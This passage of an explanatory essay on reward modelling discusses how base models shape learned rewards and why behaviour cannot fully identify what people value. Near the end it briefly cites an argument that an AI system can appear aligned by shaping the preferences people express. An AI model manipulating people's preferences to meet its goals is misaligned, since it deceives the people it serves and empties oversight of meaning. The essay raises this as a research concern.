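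The gap stopped narrowing after each model had seen about 50,000 of the 77,000 comparisons, judging by the batch size, and changed little over the rest of the dataset and a second full pass. Across separate runs, however, larger datasets left smaller gaps, and the source of the data mattered little. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

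That figure does not apply to other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its lean did not shrink during training on Skywork and may have grown. A gap remained even with the largest dataset.

Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues are cautious about this result because the developers had kept the base model's output layer and added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the network's ability to generate text. This setup may also preserve the base model's tendencies, so the gap doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons are too few to close it in ordinary training.

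Their own runs may have preserved more of the base model than full training would, because they used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The runs also used fixed random seeds, so it is unclear how much the gap would vary with different seeds.

### The reference and the starting weights

A learned reward can depend on a base model in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

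One way the base model's values can enter a learned reward is through the reference policy in the formula. With ideal comparisons, though, the choice of reference affects only how the reward is written, and an explicit reward model has no reference at all.

A learned reward also depends on the base model through its starting weights, whether it is an explicit reward model or a log-ratio. Comparisons determine the reward only for the responses they cover. For other responses, it depends on how the network generalises, which depends on what the network had learned before it saw any comparisons. In DPO the starting network is usually also the reference, so the two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse.

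Two reward models can give the same scores to every response in their training data and still score the words "love" and "freedom" differently. Suppose, for example, that each base model represents a response by two numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Both weights start at zero and are then adjusted by training. Annotators have compared only two responses, P and Q, and prefer P 73% of the time, so P must score 1 more than Q. Both base models represent P as (1, 0) and Q as (0, 0), but they represent "love" and "freedom" differently.

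| Word | First base model | Reward | Second base model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| Freedom | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 |

Training sets the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0. Both reward models now fit the annotators perfectly, but one scores love above freedom and the other does the reverse, even though the annotators never expressed a view on either word. If the annotators also compared the two words and split evenly, training would raise the second weight to 1, and both words would score 1 in both models.

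Something similar probably happens in real reward models. Their last layer starts out random, so a consistent preference for love over freedom cannot come from it. The base model's influence has to come through its internal representations. Razin and colleagues found that raising one response's score also raises the scores of others with similar representations. Christian and colleagues say the actual mechanism has not yet been found.

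An earlier experiment isolates the effect of the starting weights more cleanly. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each language model, using the same comparisons but different seeds. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data.

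Reward models from different pre-training runs disagreed about less familiar text. When one reward model picked the best of many candidate responses, reward models from other runs scored its choice clearly lower than those from the same run did. Given 16 responses, two reward models from different runs picked different best ones more than half the time. Larger models still disagreed. Changing the random seed doesn't systematically favor any values, so this disagreement shows that starting weights can shape a reward even without a systematic lean in the base model. Christian and colleagues argue that the effect they found is more than seed variation, because it runs in the same direction across whole model families.

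### Where comparisons provide little information

More comparisons help only if the responses in them differ in the relevant way. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, more labels won't show which kind the annotators prefer. The paper's method finds how paired responses differ without needing labels.

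Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses to each prompt with instructions to make their values diverse, and the responses differed much more in content. Only the second kind of dataset can provide much evidence about a choice like the one between agency and communion.

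*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of contrast in two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, where the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The researchers also built about 9,500 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO could shift a model's stance substantially. On immigration, it raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a supportive answer by 0.53.

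Their results also complicate the idea that these values come from pre-training. Training on example answers changed the models' stances early and strongly, and different examples produced different stances. Llama became more neutral about immigration after training on one set of conversations and more supportive after training on another. Most reward models start from networks that have already had such training, so some of what they inherit may come from the example answers. Those answers can't fully explain the contrast over love and freedom, because it also appears in the versions of Gemma and Llama without that training.

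### Related results and limits

No one seems to have directly replicated the reward-model experiments. The closest related work is *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They asked language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used a model from cognitive science to infer how much weight the answers gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind. They trained Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets, with DPO and with reinforcement learning, and tracked the weight on each goal throughout training.

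The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The dataset made a difference, but the two base models never converged. Qwen kept a higher weight on information with every dataset and method. Christian and colleagues treat this finding as similar to their own, and the time course does resemble theirs.

But Murthy and colleagues measured policies, and a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its base model whatever the reward is. In their reinforcement learning runs, they trained both base models on scores from the same reward model, so the difference that remained between the policies cannot have come from different rewards. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that base models have a lasting effect on rewards, though it is good evidence that they have one on behaviour.

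The two studies also differ on Qwen. As a reward model, it leaned further towards communion than Llama did, but as a policy it generally gave less weight to kindness. These results don't contradict each other, because the versions and tasks differ, but they are a reason not to infer a model family's general character from one-word answers.

The most serious limit on the 2026 results is their reliance on one-word answers. Annotators mostly compare full replies, so single words lie far from the training data, where the starting weights should matter most. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much of the base model remains in the scores of ordinary replies. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues used an optimiser to search for longer high-scoring answers and saw similar patterns, but they did not use that search to test the contrast between base models. The controlled training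 also covered only three model families, one pair of values and one prompt.

Besides the annotators and the base model, the language models that wrote the responses in the preference data may influence a reward model's scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models favour the styles of particular language models, possibly for this reason. This effect can't fully explain the gap between Llama and Gemma, because their reward models were trained on identical data, but it could shift the scores of both in the same direction.

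### Separating the annotators from the base model

A high score is therefore good evidence of what annotators prefer only when the response is similar to those they compared, and only about qualities that varied between those responses. For less similar responses, the score also reflects how the base model generalises. A reward model may therefore rank freedom above love even if its annotators did not.

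Agreement between reward models with different bases is reassuring but not conclusive, because the models can share biases. In 2025, Christian and colleagues compared their ten models with the rankings of 7,530 things and ideas on a website where visitors repeatedly choose between two of them. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the visitors agreed on only about 65%. We should expect some disagreement, since the visitors were not the annotators and also saw pictures, but the models clearly share tendencies that these people do not. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that combining several reward models reduced errors but left those that all of them made. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle reports that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly. Either a biased base model or a narrow set of annotators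 could cause this.

To tell these causes apart, researchers would need pairs of equally good responses that differ in the value of interest, with several labels for each pair. Before paying for labels, they could use the method of Movva and colleagues to check that the responses differ in that value. They would then collect labels from two groups who disagree, take two base models, and train a reward model for each combination of base model and group. The results might look like this, where each number is the average lead of communion responses over agency responses on held-out pairs.

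| | Group that favours communion | Group that favours agency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First base model | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second base model | 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

In this invented case, changing the annotators moves the lead by 1.6, and changing the base model moves it by 0.8. We can check this split against the labels, without using a reward model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.8 means the first group should choose the communion response 69% of the time. If it does, the average over base models has correctly recovered the annotators' part, and the remaining ±0.4 comes from the base models.

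As with the proposed test of different references, repeating the experiment with more comparisons would show whether that contribution is only due to a lack of data. If it is, the contribution should shrink towards zero while the difference between the groups stays at 1.6.

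## Whether a reward inferred from people states what they value

A commuter drives to work on 70% of days, takes the bus on 20% and cycles on 10%. To infer how much the commuter values each option, an observer can compute a log-ratio, as for a language model, but must first choose a reference policy because there is no saved checkpoint to use. The table compares two candidates, with β = 1. One gives all three options equal probability, and the other represents a habit of driving on 80% of days, taking the bus on 15% and cycling on 5%.

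| Option | Share of days | Reward, uniform reference | Reward, habit reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 70% | 0.74 | −0.13 |
| Bus | 20% | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Cycling | 10% | −1.20 | 0.69 |

With the uniform reference, the commuter values driving most and cycling least. The habit reference reverses the order, because the commuter drives less than habit alone would predict and cycles twice as much. If the habit were 70, 20 and 10%, all three rewards would be zero. By the exchange identity, these explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing the commuter for longer would not distinguish them. A city that wanted to help such commuters might build a car park if it assumed the uniform reference and a cycle lane if it assumed the habit reference.

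Offering money does not show which reading is right. Suppose an employer pays a cycling bonus worth 0.69 in reward. On either reading, cycling becomes twice as likely relative to the other options, so the commuter drives on 64% of days and uses the bus and the bicycle on 18% each. The size of the response shows how strongly rewards affect choices, but nothing about the reference.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

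*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) puts the problem in a more general form. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A perfectly rational planner always picks the best action, while the commuter's planner might start from a default and tilt it towards the reward. The observer sees only the resulting policy.

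Their first theorem is that any policy is compatible with any reward. The one-line proof pairs the reward with a planner that ignores it and always returns the observed policy. Nobody would accept this as a description of a person, but behaviour can't rule it out. Watching the person in other environments helps when the planner is known, but not when it is unknown, because a planner of this kind can reproduce the behaviour in all of them.

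Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Given a program for any pair that fits, one more instruction (apply the planner to the reward) yields the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair. But a few instructions also suffice to get from the policy to a pair that is useless:

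- a planner that always returns this policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the signs of that reward reversed.

All of these are about as simple as any explanation can be. The true explanation also has a sign-reversed version. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so does the opposite reward with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The two reversals add very little to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a commuter who likes cycling from one who hates it and reliably chooses badly.

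Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is more complex, though it might be equally simple, in which case it would at least be among the candidates. A believable planner has to include the size of every bias. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and the planner would have to reproduce that difference. People also disagree about what counts as rational. In another study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A split between planner and reward that matches one person's judgment therefore contains information that is not in the behaviour. The argument assumes a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider running time,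 and the argument does not depend on ignoring it.

Because of this ambiguity, if a helper knows nothing about the planner, then for any course of action there is a reward, compatible with everything observed, under which the helper falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

### Assumptions that pick out one split

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative. Choosing either a uniform policy or a habit as the commuter's reference is a normative assumption.

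Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a less arbitrary assumption called resource rationality, which treats human errors as the result of using limited time and computing power sensibly. A commuting habit, for instance, saves people from planning the journey every morning. This assumption makes the planner that seeks the worst option implausible, since a lack of time would not make anyone reliably choose the worst option. It also gives more weight to choices that people make after long thought.

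Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this approach and thought it extremely difficult in practice. One version explains biases as optimal in the environments where humans evolved, and they object that this would equate human goals with evolution's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not rely on that version, but they still have to decide what good reasoning looks like before inferring what anyone values. Resource rationality is therefore still a normative assumption, though a more acceptable one than most.

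Evidence about how a person decides can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a full house at poker, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money, and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both rewards explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

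If Alice were a computer program, researchers could check whether she bases her estimate on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, provided the program's variables represent what their names suggest. For a human Alice, they would have to establish what the signals in her brain represent. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would be easier, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that drawing conclusions from this already involves many normative assumptions about her.

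### Whether people have a default policy

There is reason to think that people have defaults and that a uniform reference is often wrong. In Ortega and Braun's 2013 theory of decision-making, which borrows from thermodynamics, a person starts from a prior policy, and thinking about a choice uses resources in proportion to the KL divergence from that prior. This is the penalised objective again, with β setting how heavily thinking is penalised. When the penalty is too high, the person follows the prior.

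Piray and Daw's 2021 theory of linear reinforcement learning offers a reason why the brain might work this way. It builds on Todorov's control problems, in which a KL penalty makes the equations for long-term values linear. A brain that plans like this can store one map of where its default policy tends to lead and reuse it when its goals change, but its choices are slightly biased towards the default. Piray and Daw connect this bias with the effort people need to override a practised response.

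Both theories make defaults plausible, but an observer cannot use either to work out a particular commuter's default. They also do not establish whether a default is mere habit or contains values of its own. The log-ratio treats the default as mere habit, because it subtracts the whole default and counts only the remainder as reward.

That can discard a lot of evidence about what people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people may store the results of earlier evaluations and act on them without reconsidering their values. The commuter may have compared the options carefully when the children needed a lift to school, and mostly driven since. The habit would then reflect a judgment, although possibly an outdated one.

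Customs are a harder case. Someone might keep a weekly day of rest 99 weeks in 100, in a community that keeps it 98 weeks in 100. With a uniform reference, resting has a reward 4.6 higher than working. With the community's practice as the reference, the difference is only 0.70, less than the 0.83 by which the commuter seems to prefer cycling to driving. Yet this person may consider the day of rest one of the most important things in life, and using the community's practice as the reference removes most of the evidence for that.

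An observer could count part of the default as value by moving some fraction of β log π_ref into the reward. For the commuter, driving ranks first again once that fraction exceeds about 30%. The ranking therefore depends on how much the commuter endorses the habit, which the record of journeys does not show.

### What comparisons assume about people

Asking people to compare two answers does not require a reference policy, but choosing an answer is also behaviour, and people can have defaults when they do it. If labellers with no opinion pick the longer answer 60% of the time, the fitted reward will be 0.41 higher for the longer answer in every pair. Researchers can cancel a habit of picking the answer on the left by shuffling positions, but shuffling cannot cancel a habit of picking the longer answer, because length is part of the answer itself. They need a further assumption to decide whether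 labellers value length or pick longer answers by default.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that labellers' mistakes become steadily rarer as the difference in reward grows. Real labellers sometimes click carelessly even when the choice is easy. If they choose at random one time in ten, true reward differences of 1 and 4 will appear as 0.89 and 2.65. The order is still right, but the larger difference looks about three times the smaller one instead of four times.

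Knox and colleagues' warning about mistaking advantage for reward is based on an earlier experiment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people judge short stretches of behaviour by total reward or by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

Their participants watched a delivery van move around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. The researchers knew the true reward because they had set these amounts, which they also taught to the participants. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model gave the participants' actual choices a geometric mean probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the total reward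 model and 50% for guessing.

The regret model has a small advantage, but neither model predicted individual choices well. With few comparisons, the regret model more often led to a reward that produced near-optimal driving, while with the largest training sets both models always did. However, the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the total-reward model, and without that batch it did worse than moving at random.

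The difference matters more when luck is involved. A gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability is better than a safe option worth 0, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. People who judge outcomes without error will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so their answers can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. People who judge regret will prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if they see it lose, and the safe option when the prize is 9.

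Total reward and regret rank complete answers to a single prompt the same way, but they can differ in a long conversation, because a labeller may prefer a reply for where it leads. Developers usually train a model to get the highest score for its next reply and ignore later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but Knox and colleagues (2023) argue that it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the later consequences.

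Judging regret requires people to know what the best course of action was. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows what can happen when people are mistaken about this. A robot is looking for treasure on a grid. One path takes it two steps towards the treasure, and the other takes it one step to the left edge, which is a dead end. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the left edge. A learner that knows the true layout, and assumes the person does too, will infer that there is something valuable at the left edge.

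Marklund and Van Roy's solution is to fit two functions to the choices, a reward for what happens in each stretch and an estimate of the future reward the person expects from the stretch's final state. The mistaken belief about the left edge then goes into the estimate, and the reward stays correct. They prove that this separates goals from beliefs if a reward can represent the person's preferences and the person imagines the future consistently, even if wrongly. They also show that the method still finds an acceptable reward if people only add up the rewards they see.

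Researchers can also try to change how labellers judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and interfaces that lead people to judge as a chosen preference model assumes, which makes that model more accurate. Knox and colleagues had suspected in 2022 that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are asked. The training solves a real problem if it only changes the form in which people report their values, but if it changes which considerations they take into account, the fitted reward will partly reflect the training.

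### Small errors in the model of a person

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse this for rewards inferred from behaviour in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-term value divided by a temperature, which sets how random their choices are.

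Even if the model gets the exact probabilities of a person's actions wrong, it leads to a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the action the person takes most often in every situation is also the best one. The commuter with a driving habit violates this condition, because driving is the option they choose most often and value least. For the reward to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about the temperature.

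Errors about the person's discount factor, or about how actions lead to new states, can be far more damaging. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight error in either can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This can happen through potential shaping. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.95 and the observer assumes 0.94. The observer can add a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 in some state without changing the fit. At the true discount factor, the term no longer cancels, so it leaves a false penalty of 10 on every step into that state.

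They also prove, using rewards close to zero, that a tiny change in the observed policy can completely reverse the inferred reward. With β = 1, someone who values one option 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Few observers could tell these two people apart. An observer can infer only the ratio of reward to β from behaviour, so a nearly indifferent person, who may not mind much if the observer is wrong, looks the same as someone who cares a great deal but chooses very erratically.

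These worst-case results do not show that typical errors are this large. An observer who avoided extreme potentials would be safer in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human irrationality caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. The results about discounting and transitions do not apply to comparisons of complete answers, which is a good reason to prefer such comparisons where people can give them.

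The discount factor is a serious weakness for behaviour that unfolds over time, because people do not seem to have a constant one. Psychologists usually find that hyperbolic discounting fits better, where a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefits. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

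Someone who does not foresee this change of mind will pay for the gym and never exercise. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor might conclude that this person enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that, even with the right model, such people's behaviour does not in general contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. It is also unclear what that policy should be here, because the person wants to exercise when buying the membership but wants to go home when standing in the gym.

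### Preferences and values

Even if an observer overcame all these difficulties and found the commuter's reward, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would deny that it states what the commuter values. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from values such as health, thrift or honesty, which are the reasons behind the ranking.

The distinction matters when the options change. One commuter may cycle for the exercise and another to save money, and both may give cycling a reward of 0.69. If the bus becomes free, only the second has a reason to switch. A reward that measures only how much each likes cycling can't be used to predict this difference.

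Some choices may have no ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one with material security but no political freedom. This person may think that neither option is better and that they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, a small sum of money added to either option would decide the matter, and it may well not. A single reward can't represent this because it must score one option higher or both the same.

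Still, a reward may be useful evidence of what people value without being the same thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They say that in narrow contexts people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other, and a single reward can represent the result. One of their examples is travel planning, where people trade time against comfort, so the commuter's choice is a favourable case for using a single reward. They object to using such a reward in other contexts. For example, labellers who judge how well an answer follows instructions have not judged whether it is good for the user overall.

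The reply is convincing if the observer also says what the reward is evidence of. A reward of 0.69 for cycling has a definite meaning only relative to the habit assumed as the reference. Stated together with that habit, it is a claim that other evidence can support or contradict.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a further difficulty by arguing that people form their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems. If a system counts as aligned whenever it satisfies the preferences people express, it can succeed by shaping those preferences. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann note that a naive observer who sees people buy a product because of a manipulative advertisement will conclude that they like it. Whether the advertisement changed their reward or led them to act against it again depends on how their behaviour is split into a planner and a reward.

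### Observations that would reveal a default

If the commuter's default and rewards are fixed, changing how much effort thinking takes would reveal the default. The table shows how often the commuter would drive under each explanation. The last row is for a commuter who has moved to a new town, assuming the move removes any habit but doesn't change the rewards.

| Situation | Driving, uniform reference | Driving, habit reference |
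|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day (β = 1) | 70% | 70% |
| Little time to think (β = 2) | 52% | 75% |
| Plenty of time to think (β = 0.5) | 91% | 57% |
| After moving to a new town (β = 1) | 70% | 21% |

Under pressure, a commuter with a driving habit drives more, while one with a uniform default chooses more randomly. An observer who knows the ratio between two values of β can calculate both the default and the relative rewards from the two policies. In practice, pressure may also change the rewards, since someone in a hurry cares more about speed. Similarly, a move changes distances and bus routes as well as habits. The observer would therefore need several such changes, with different side effects, that all implied the same default.

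The commuter's history provides another test. Suppose the habit follows recent behaviour, so that next year's default is this year's 70, 20 and 10%. If cycling has the highest reward, the commuter should then drive on only 57% of days next year, and on fewer in later years. If the commuter kept to 70, 20 and 10% for a decade, that would be evidence against this explanation.

Asking the commuter to compare cycling with driving would separate the two explanations most directly. If these judgments are as noisy as the daily choices, the habit explanation predicts that the commuter will prefer cycling about seven times in ten, and the uniform one predicts one time in eight. But a commuter who says cycling is better and keeps driving may be held back by habit, or may just be giving a respectable answer. To learn how much of the default the commuter values, the observer would have to ask something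 else, such as whether the commuter would give up the driving habit if doing so took no effort.
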